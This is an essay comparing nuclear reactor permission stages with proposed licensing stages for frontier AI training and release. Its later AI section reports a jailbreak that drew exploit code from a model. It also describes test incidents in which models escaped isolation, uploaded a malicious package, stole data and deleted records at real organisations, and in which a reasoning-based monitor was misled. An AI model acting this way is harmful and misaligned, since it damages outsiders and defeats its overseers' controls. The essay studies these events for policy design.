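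Another proposal is a bond, money that the company deposits before construction and may lose later. If the company loses the bond when it is refused permission to operate, it will fight harder and the regulator may hesitate even more. A bond works better if it pays for specific work, such as dismantling the plant or making late safety changes. It then protects taxpayers, and a company that is short of cash cannot use that as an excuse.

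How hard a company resists a refusal also depends on who bears the loss. *The Impact of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Activity* (Berry and Loudenslager, 1987) reported estimates that American regulators might have to divide as much as $66 billion of spending on abandoned plants between customers and shareholders. Compensation made it easier for LILCO to give up Shoreham, but a company that expects compensation has less reason to be careful.

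A reasonable compromise is to divide the loss according to its cause. The state would pay when it changed its nuclear policy or issued a defective permit, and the owner would pay when it built badly. Germany gave RWE, the owner of Mülheim-Kärlich, a form of compensation. Under the nuclear phase-out agreement of 2000, RWE dropped its claim for damages and received the right to generate an additional 107 terawatt-hours at other plants.

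Regulators can also publish in advance the findings that would lead them to refuse. When ONR adds a hold point to a licensee's proposal under its derived powers, it expects to agree the criteria for release as well as the method. Criteria written before construction protect the company from new demands and make it harder for the regulator to lower its standards for an expensive plant.

Licensing requirements protect the public only if they remain in force until the licensing decision. The NRC dropped its requirement for state and local participation in emergency planning while that requirement was blocking two finished plants. It had a respectable reason, since the old rule let local governments veto a plant by refusing to plan. But the timing made it look as if the NRC had changed the rule because of what the plants had cost. A regulator could reduce that suspicion by applying a relaxed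 rule to a finished plant only after an outside body had agreed that the old rule was wrong for every plant, including those not yet started.

Finally, different people could make the early and late decisions. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for this idea in a working organisation. Guenzel similarly found that attachment to costly takeovers weakened when the chief executive changed. A regulator could give the final decision to officials who had not approved construction, while keeping the original inspectors available to explain what they knew at the time.

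## Whether permission stages cause delay and cost overruns

Regulation can delay a plant or raise its cost in several ways that are easy to confuse. A company may have to wait for a decision, change its design to meet the rules, or redo work because the rules changed during construction. Only the waiting is caused by permission stages themselves. Design requirements don't depend on hold points, since a country without any could still enforce thick containment walls by prosecuting companies that built thin ones. Hold points also don't require rules to change, and a country could keep all of them while leaving its rules the same for 20 years.

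Permission stages do affect the other costs. A company can't quietly ignore a rule if it needs the regulator's consent to continue, and a second review late in construction lets the regulator apply new standards to an old design.

### When a three-month review costs nothing

A review delays a project only if it is on the critical path. In a hypothetical example, workers need 18 months to install a plant's remaining pipes and cables. The company can choose when to submit the safety case for loading fuel, which the regulator needs three months to review.

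| | Early submission | Late submission |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits the safety case | Month 9 | Month 18 |
| Regulator decides | Month 12 | Month 21 |
| Workers finish the pipes and cables | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Fuel loading can start | Month 18 | Month 21 |
| Delay to the project | None | Three months |

The regulator works equally fast in both cases. With the early submission, it could have taken nine months instead of three without delaying anything.

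Three months on the critical path at Hinkley Point C would cost roughly €740 million in interest, or €8 million a day. This estimate applies the 6.9% annual cost of capital that EDF's *Annual Results 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) uses for the project to the value of its assets, which EDF's *Half Year Results Financial Report 2026* (2026) puts at about €43 billion before write-downs.

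That figure overstates the loss, because the money already spent is a sunk cost and a delay only postpones the plant's income. EDF estimates that six more months of commissioning would reduce the project's value by £1.0 billion, so three months would cost roughly £500 million. The same delay would cost far less before construction. A company that had spent £200 million on design and site studies would pay about £3.5 million in interest over three months.

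Waits at late hold points have been short at the plants with good records. The French regulator decided each of EDF's start-up requests at Flamanville 3 within days, and the NRC cleared each Vogtle unit for fuel loading just as quickly. EDF waited almost three years for permission to load fuel at Flamanville, but welders were still repairing the steam pipes for most of that time.

These figures have a weakness, because a company's own delays can hide how slow the regulator is. If the pipes and cables in the example took 30 months, even a year-long review would add no delay, though the same review might hold up a well-run project.

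### What the American cost figures show

The physicist Bernard Cohen made an influential case that changing rules ruined the economics of American nuclear power. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), he used estimates that an engineering firm had prepared for the Department of Energy. These estimates gave the cost of a standard 1,000-megawatt plant in different years, based on plants then under construction.

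Cohen calculated that projects started in 1980 would take 12 years, compared with seven for those started in 1971, and that the extra time roughly doubled the final cost. The cost of labour and materials also roughly doubled in real terms. Cohen attributed the combined fourfold increase entirely to "regulatory ratcheting", in which the NRC tightened its rules but never loosened them. During the 1970s, new requirements increased the steel in a plant by 41% and the piping by 50%.

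Cohen used a separate term, "regulatory turbulence", for rules that changed during construction. Some companies had to chip out concrete they had already poured. A supervisor who found a pipe in the way could no longer move it a few inches without first asking the engineers at head office to recalculate its earthquake resistance, while the welders stood idle.

The evidence for more materials and costly rework is persuasive, but Cohen's figures do not support blaming regulation for the whole cost increase. Between 1976 and 1988, the estimated cost of a typical nuclear plant rose by 13.6% a year while general inflation was 5.7%, so the real cost rose to about 2.4 times its original level. The best-run nuclear projects had the same regulator, but their costs rose by 8.4% a year. Over the same 12 years, that rate would mean a real increase of about 35%, compared with 25% for coal plants.

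Selecting the cheapest projects in hindsight makes nuclear construction look easier than it was, and some may have been nearly finished when the rules changed. Even so, the gap suggests that management, or the timing of rule changes, mattered a great deal.

Cohen's figures give only an upper limit on the time spent waiting for permission to build. The time from starting a project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980. That period included the company's own design work and environmental studies as well as the regulator's review and the public hearings.

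In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) compared the construction costs of 107 American nuclear plants, excluding interest. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, so repeating a design did not make it cheaper to build.

The researchers then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the cost increase. This fits Cohen's description of endless redesign and checking, but it would also fit a badly managed site, because the accounts show that a company paid an engineer to redraw a pipe but not whether a new rule or an earlier mistake was the reason.

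Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building in more detail by comparing old and new design drawings. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. They also found that workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

Cohen relied on the Department of Energy's cost database, as did Eash-Gates and colleagues, so their agreement that labour and engineering costs rose sharply is not independent confirmation. The database's compilers blamed a mixture of causes, including new regulations and inflexible quality checks, but also companies that started construction too soon after engineering.

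### Comparisons between countries

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared reactors in France and the United States. Delay usually raises a project's cost, but high cost may also cause delay because the owner runs short of money. They therefore estimated construction cost and time together, using changes in expected electricity demand to help separate cause from effect.

They found that countries built faster, and therefore more cheaply, when they had fewer different designs under construction at once. Experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again, while new designs raised costs. This is good evidence for standardization, but it does not measure the effect of regulation. A regulator that keeps changing its rules can prevent companies from repeating a design, so regulation may cause some of the extra cost of building different designs.

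Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* presented the study as showing that the American increase was largely due to regulation after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The international comparison shows that such steep increases were not inevitable. But it does not isolate the effect of American regulation, because interest rates also rose sharply around 1980 and some companies deliberately slowed their projects in response to weak demand for electricity.

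Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) and Gilbert and colleagues (2017) objected in published replies that the study used "overnight" costs, which assume that a company builds the plant instantly and pays no interest. They also doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the industry without an independent audit. Lovering and colleagues defended overnight costs as the fairest way to compare construction in different countries and periods.

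Leaving out interest is reasonable when comparing designs or builders. But interest is the main cost of waiting for a decision, so a study that omits it cannot show how much permission stages cost. None of these four studies measured how long a plant was ready and waiting for its regulator to decide.

### Vogtle: two interested parties

The NRC's finding that it did not unnecessarily delay Vogtle covers the construction period. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, also counts earlier delays. Its *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022) lists as "regulatory delays" an 11-month delay in approving the design, an 8-month delay in issuing the licence, a redesign to withstand aircraft impact, 215 licensing actions and 143,000 hours of inspection.

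Both accounts could be true, since they cover different periods, but each party had a stake in the findings. NRC staff were assessing their own agency and decided which delays counted as unnecessary. The Nuclear Energy Institute represents companies that pay the NRC's fees and would benefit from lighter rules.

The delays to the design approval and the licence probably overlapped, because the licence relied on a revised design that the NRC had approved only weeks earlier. Without any overlap, they would total 19 months. Unit 3 went into service in 2023, about seven years later than originally planned, so the two delays account for less than a quarter of that delay.

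Some of the 11 months also resulted from a change in the rules. In 2009, after it had certified the AP1000, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting the plant. Westinghouse strengthened the building around the reactor, and the NRC had to review the new structure. A faster review would have saved some time, but it would not have shortened Westinghouse's redesign.

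The inspection hours are a cost rather than a delay. At about $300 an hour, roughly the NRC's rate at the time, 143,000 hours would cost $43 million. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the whole project's estimated cost at $25 billion in 2020. The company's own staff must have spent many more hours preparing for inspections and answering questions, but Nichol's list does not include them.

Some of the inspections resulted from the project's own problems. After Westinghouse went bankrupt, the owner changed the contractors running the site, and the NRC had to repeat its quality assurance inspections.

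The licensing actions are harder to judge. The NRC usually met the dates the company requested, but the company chose those dates knowing how long reviews took, so meeting them does not prove that the reviews caused no delay.

### Flamanville 3: an unfinished design and poor welding

EDF originally expected to build Flamanville 3 in 54 months for €3.3 billion. In 2019, at the French finance minister's request, it asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong.

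Folz's report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), called the original estimates unrealistic. It found that EDF had started construction before enough of the design was complete, had organised the project badly and had poor relations with its contractors. French industry had also lost many of the necessary skills, especially in welding, during the long gap since the previous reactors were built.

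Folz included changing regulation among the causes. France adopted new rules for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, two years before construction started at Flamanville. The designers and manufacturers therefore had to learn how to meet the new rules while working on the plant.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, similarly criticised EDF's estimates and organisation in *La filière EPR* (2020). It put the full cost at €19.1 billion, including €6.7 billion of finance and other costs that EDF's construction figure left out. EDF now puts the construction cost at €13.2 billion, in 2015 prices, and has recorded another €3.5 billion of interest.

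These inquiries are more convincing than either account of Vogtle. Folz blamed mainly EDF and its suppliers even though EDF had commissioned him, and the audit court had no commercial interest in the result. Both had hindsight, but many of the faults, such as starting construction with an incomplete design, were visible at the time.

The steam pipe welds show why it can be hard to assign a delay to one cause. EDF had promised exceptionally good pipes so that its safety case would not have to cover the consequences of a break. Its contractors did not meet that standard, and ASN insisted on repairs before start-up. The delay resulted from poor welding, a demanding standard and a regulator able to enforce it. Without the hold point, EDF could have started up earlier, but with pipes that did not meet the standard that its safety case relied on.

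### The British taskforce

In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce reviewing civil and defence nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and described regulation as central to its relative decline. The taskforce found that projects faced too many regulators with no clear leader, and that regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It also blamed slow ministerial decisions and laws that put process before results.

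The taskforce also criticized the industry. Much of it is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to reduce costs or challenge excessive demands. The taskforce acknowledged that regulation is "not the only factor" in whether projects succeed.

The taskforce gathered evidence through public consultations, workshops and site visits. It did not cite individual responses in the main text, to encourage people to speak openly. This is a good way to find problems, but readers cannot check many of the examples or work out how much each problem costs. The prime minister had also asked for radical reforms, which may have encouraged the taskforce to concentrate on what was wrong.

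Many of the recommendations concern planning, environmental assessments and the level of risk that regulators should accept, rather than safety hold points. The taskforce wanted the government to set a national standard for tolerable risk, and wanted a new commission to make the final decision on major regulatory questions.

The UK Government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government would immediately appoint one lead regulator for each nuclear project and expected to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

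### Why Hinkley Point C slipped to 2030

When the estimate for the whole Hinkley Point C project was £18 billion, its first reactor was due in 2025. Building's *First British nuclear reactor for generation won’t be operational until 2030* reported that the estimate had reached £35 billion.

In January 2024 EDF set out three scenarios for Hinkley Point C, with the first reactor starting in 2029, 2030 or 2031. World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost* said the earliest date depended on how productively workers installed the electrical and mechanical equipment. By the end of 2025 that work was a year behind the 2024 forecast. EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026) moved the start to 2030 and attributed the delay to this work. Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR projects drive Framatome growth* attributed it more specifically to low productivity in installing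 pipes and cables. In July 2026 EDF reported that the work had advanced but was still behind schedule.

EDF has a legal duty to inform its investors accurately, which makes its explanation fairly credible. But it needs many more consents from ONR, and the taskforce found that companies rarely challenge regulators because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. The fact that EDF did not blame ONR is therefore only weak evidence that ONR played no part.

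British rules did affect the design. Stuart Crooks, the project's managing director, told staff in January 2024 that adapting the EPR for Britain had required 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. These changes help explain why the plant is expensive and has so much to install, but they explain less of the delay from 2029 to 2030, because EDF already knew about them when it made the 2024 forecast.

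The regulator may still be partly responsible for slow installation, because detailed quality checks could reduce the number of pipes workers install in a day. But this slowdown would come from meeting the rules, and having fewer hold points would not remove it.

### The critics' best case

Critics of the present system can argue that permission stages raise costs even when regulators answer quickly, because investors may fear a long wait more than the record justifies. Suppose a company builds a plant over eight years with an average debt of £5 billion, and lenders charge one percentage point more because the last permission is uncertain. The company pays an extra £400 million in interest even if the regulator approves everything on time. If the higher rate makes the project unprofitable, nobody builds the plant, and studies of delays don't include it.

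Excessive caution also usually goes unpunished. Fingleton argued that this system "punishes failure but cannot reward success". If a regulator approves a plant that later has an accident, everyone can see the mistake, but if it demands an unnecessary safety system, customers pay slightly more for electricity and probably never learn why.

Companies can also become too cautious. One told the taskforce that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said that nobody had asked about it. Better early contact might have prevented this. Any resulting delay or expense would not appear in records of waiting times.

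*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power, argues more broadly that a lack of standardization cannot be the main cause of rising costs, because costs have risen in countries with very different nuclear industries, including France, which standardized its reactors. It gives the EPR's double containment as an example of added safety features. The argument is suggestive, but countries also share other problems, such as long gaps between projects and the difficulty of managing very large sites.

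### The defenders' best case

Defenders of permission stages can reply that companies caused most of the delay that has been explained in detail. EDF started building Flamanville 3 before the design was complete, and its contractors made poor welds. At Hinkley Point C, the latest delay came from installing pipes and cables. Vogtle's owner had to replace the contractors running the site halfway through construction. In each case, most of the delay would have happened even if the regulator had answered every request the same day.

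Large rail and airport projects have no nuclear regulator and also run late. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that nuclear plants go over budget more often, and by more, than other kinds of power station. That research links the difference to less modular designs and more complicated project management, but regulation could contribute to both.

Defenders of permission stages also have to define poor workmanship. A weld can be good enough for a gas-fired power station and still fail a nuclear inspection. Whether the welder or the rule caused the delay then depends on how much safety the stricter standard adds. The Flamanville welds are fairly easy to judge because EDF chose the standard itself and based its safety case on it.

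### Evidence that would separate them

Regulators and companies could settle much of the argument about delay by publishing three dates for each hold point: when the company submitted complete evidence, when the site was otherwise ready, and when the regulator decided. Suppose they have agreed on a three-month review. The company submits its evidence in month 17, the site is ready in month 18, and the regulator decides in month 22. The project has lost four months, two because the regulator missed its month 20 deadline and two because the company submitted its evidence late.

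A log of design changes would help explain the remaining costs. For each change, the company would record the date, the cost and whether the reason was a new rule, the regulator's interpretation of an existing rule, a design error or the owner's preference. An independent engineer should check a sample of the entries, since companies have a reason to blame the rules.

Researchers could also compare the same reactor design under different regulators. The first AP1000 at Sanmen in China began operating about five years late, which suggests that the new design caused some of Vogtle's problems. The first EPR at Taishan, also in China, took about nine years to build, roughly half as long as Olkiluoto 3. But its builders started later, could learn from the European projects and had far more recent experience.

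Comparing total construction times is therefore crude. Researchers could learn more about the effect of national rules by comparing the amount of steel and concrete in each version of the plant, and more about productivity by comparing the hours needed to install each tonne. They would still have to separate hours spent on required inspections from hours spent correcting mistakes.

The effect on investors needs a different test, because researchers cannot study plants that were never built. They could compare the interest rates lenders offer before and after a reform that makes decisions more predictable without changing the safety standard, such as the NRC's new target dates for hearings. If the dates prove reliable and lenders still do not offer better terms, fear of a late decision was probably not the reason nuclear projects were so expensive to finance.

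## Permission stages for AI training and deployment

No country puts AI developers through a series of permission stages like those for a nuclear reactor. Developers mostly set their own hold points, while the European Union and some American states require them to disclose those decisions. In June 2026, however, the US government made a company withdraw two models it had released, then controlled when it could release them again.

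The rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on a large computer cluster for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

### Commitments, duties and permission

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. In these frameworks, a developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises to have certain safeguards ready before using or releasing a model with those capabilities. The developer sets these hold points, decides when to lift them, and can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic has done several times.

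Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter assess each model's risks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and report to the Commission by the time they put the model on the market. The Commission does not have to approve the report, but it can later demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

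California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, and neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

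China comes closest to having a standing permission stage, because a company must register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may output.

| Rule | What the developer does | Can it go ahead if the government does not answer? |
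|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Sets and releases its own hold points | Yes; no government is involved |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notifies the Commission and reports on each model | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Publishes a framework and reports, and discloses incidents | Yes |
| US framework under the June 2026 executive order | Gives the government early access | Yes in law, but OpenAI waited |
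| US export-control order of 12 June 2026 | Stops access by foreign nationals until the government lifts the order | No |
| Chinese registration | Registers a public service before launch | No |

### The American actions of June 2026

The American rules are the hardest to classify because the government has kept them secret. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls them a de facto licensing system. In October, outsiders did not know which models the rules covered, who had seen them, or whether a developer could also share its model with foreign governments.

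The formal basis is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Because that release is limited, the public may have to wait longer.

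The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not have required permission without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

Ten days later the government used export controls instead. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

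The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models, some of them much weaker, could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

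On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter informing Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The two models had therefore faced a real permission stage for 18 days. The order worked like the British power to prohibit a chemical site from operating, since the government imposed it after the activity had begun.

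OpenAI received no such order. When it introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the Center for American Progress, cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The model became public a day later, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

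The June order looks partly like a genuine safety refusal, because Anthropic regained permission after correcting the fault. But the government did not publish its reasons, and it took no action against other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same thing. Transformer, a publication about AI, suspected that the administration was continuing its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and without those reasons outsiders cannot judge which side was right.

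### Proposals for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an influential early case for controlling frontier models. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might license the release of these models and possibly their development.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether governments could approve AI models as they approve new drugs. A drug company runs trials to a required standard, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug. Carpenter and Ezell found that AI fits this process poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, and several companies may handle a model between training and use. They expected better testing methods to solve some of these problems.

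The main proposals of 2025 put less weight on approving individual models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, partly because officials would struggle to keep a legal definition of a dangerous model up to date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, favoured disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. California adopted much of this approach in SB 53.

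A regulator can oversee both an AI developer and its individual models, much as Britain's nuclear regulator uses both site licences and consents. It could examine the developer's security, staff and testing methods once a year, which would leave less to check for each new model.

In 2026 Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. OpenAI has proposed writing the state laws into federal law, overriding the states, and strengthening the government's testing centre, CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press.

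### A schedule for one model

Suppose a developer plans a four-month training run with ten times the computing power it used for its previous model. The schedule below and its figures are invented, but they illustrate what a regulator would have to specify.

| Stage | Hazard that begins there | Evidence available | Pass criterion | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | Weights worth stealing will soon exist | Forecasts from smaller models; an outside team's attempt to break into the cluster | Present safeguards can handle the forecast capabilities, and the outside team cannot reach the weights | Yes, though the developer may lose money on reserved computers |
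| At 25%, 50% and 100% of the planned computation | The model may gain dangerous capabilities that nobody forecast | Tests on saved copies of the model | Results fall within the forecast range, or a revised safety case explains why it is safe to continue | Yes; the developer can return to an earlier copy |
| Before internal use, including any test on a machine that might reach the internet | The model can act on real systems and on the developer's own code | Trial runs in a sealed copy of the system; staged attacks to test the monitoring | Testers find no way out, monitoring stops 99 of 100 staged attacks, and the model does nothing seriously harmful in 3,000 varied runs | Access, yes; damage to outsiders, often not |
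| Before public release | Many people can misuse the model | Capability tests without safeguards; outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | The model gives attackers little that they could not already get elsewhere | Mostly, if the developer keeps the weights; no, if it publishes them |
| On a major modification | New tools, training or users create risks that the earlier tests did not cover | Repeats of the tests that the change could affect | The model stays within the limits set at release | Usually; the developer can restore the old version |

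Before the training run, a notification may be enough, because little can go wrong at that point except in the plan. The developer could send its plan to the regulator and start after 21 days unless the regulator objected, as an offshore company does before drilling a well.

The stages during training are unevenly spaced because a model's capabilities tend to depend on how many times the computation has doubled. Going from 25% to 50% of the planned computation is about as large a step as going from 50% to 100%. In a four-month run with steady computing power, the developer reaches these points after one, two and four months. Testers can examine a saved copy while training continues, so the developer loses time only if testing is unfinished at the next point. If a test score exceeds the forecast, the developer should stop at once.

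The stage before internal use may come during training, because developers often train models by having them use software tools. The regulator should therefore tie this stage to the model's first access to those tools. The stage also needs a firmer control, such as a formal consent, because outsiders who never agreed to the risk can be harmed.

The criterion of 3,000 runs comes from a standard calculation. If a model does something seriously harmful in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. A clean result therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

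That may still be too high. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would miss it about 55% of the time, and a model that performed a million similar tasks a year would cause about 200 serious incidents. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is much harder to show than the absence of harmful acts.

The requirements for public release should depend on whether the developer keeps the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can start with a small group of users and can switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the model has to pass the release test without those safeguards.

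The regulator could apply the offshore test of a material change to later changes. As on an oil platform, the developer should compare each update with the last version the regulator reviewed, so that small changes do not add up unnoticed.

### Harm during testing

Serious harm from AI can happen before public release, the stage that much of the licensing debate concerns. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

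In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 created an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so a permission stage that applied only to finished models would not have covered it.

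Checking the internet connection beforehand would probably have prevented all four. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have been enough. But isolation can fail: in July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's own search, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

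The schedule therefore requires monitoring as well as isolation. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Another monitor, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A developer should test its monitors with misleading explanations as well as open attacks.

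Government testers need the same controls. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. A regulator that asks for more testing before release also creates more chances for such an accident, so someone other than the testers should check the test arrangements first.

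### Differences from a reactor

A reactor becomes more dangerous at visible steps, such as first criticality, but an AI model has no equivalent, because its capabilities grow throughout training and users can extend them later with better tools. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a threshold, as they did for stocks of dangerous chemicals. Third Way, an American think tank, notes that laws most commonly use the amount of computation in training. A developer knows this figure before training starts, but it measures danger only indirectly, and the European threshold is a tenth of California's. The American framework's cyber tests measure a danger directly, but they cover only one kind of harm and require an existing model, so passing them cannot be a condition for starting training.

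The evidence for AI is also weaker than the evidence from testing a pipe above its working pressure, where an engineer knows fairly well what the result means. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would behave in the real world. Its earlier pre-release checks had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

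Even experts can quickly change how they interpret the same evidence. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. A Semafor column argued that there are no settled methods yet for evaluating AI models.

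This is a good reason not to treat a favourable test result as proof that a model is safe. It is a weaker argument against permission stages, because some of the evidence in the schedule is much more reliable. Testers can establish whether a machine can reach the internet, how quickly staff can shut a model down, and whether a hired team can steal the weights. A regulator could set firm criteria for these and treat behaviour test results more cautiously.

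A model's weights are also far easier to copy than a reactor. The government could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Yet Coleman reports that the American framework leaves out "open-source" models, which anyone can download and modify. The framework therefore does not review the releases that are hardest to reverse. The government may have judged that the most capable models are not open, but that could change, and the same tests would work for open and closed models.

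Few people outside the developers can judge a frontier model, and those who can depend on the developer for access. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It was able to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A public regulator would also have to keep commercial secrets, but a law could give its inspectors full access and let a second official check their reasoning.

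Some developers are abroad, and RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that restricting American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. The June order shows the problem. One of the eight models that could write the same exploit was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that capability from anyone. A government can make foreign developers seek permission before they sell in its market, but it cannot control their training runs or recall weights they have published.

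AI is easier to regulate than a reactor in some other ways. Each copy of a model has the same weights, so a test of one copy is much stronger evidence about the others than an inspection of one weld is about the next. A developer can also correct some faults cheaply at a late stage. Anthropic had its new filter ready in less than three weeks, while EDF spent years repairing the steam pipes at Flamanville. The pressure from sunk costs is therefore weaker when a filter is enough, but it returns if the only remedy is to retrain the model.

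### How much changes during a review

AI improves so quickly that evidence can go out of date while a regulator is reading it. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours.

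*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Length of review | Comparable period | Growth during the review | A ten-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Early access under the US executive order | 1.2 times | 12 hours |
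| 3 months | Usual planning period for a British nuclear permission | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 18 months | NRC review of the Long Mott reactors | 32 times | 320 hours |

The last row is the least certain because it assumes that the trend holds for five more doublings. It is also sensitive to the doubling time, and if that were four months, growth over 18 months would be about 23-fold.

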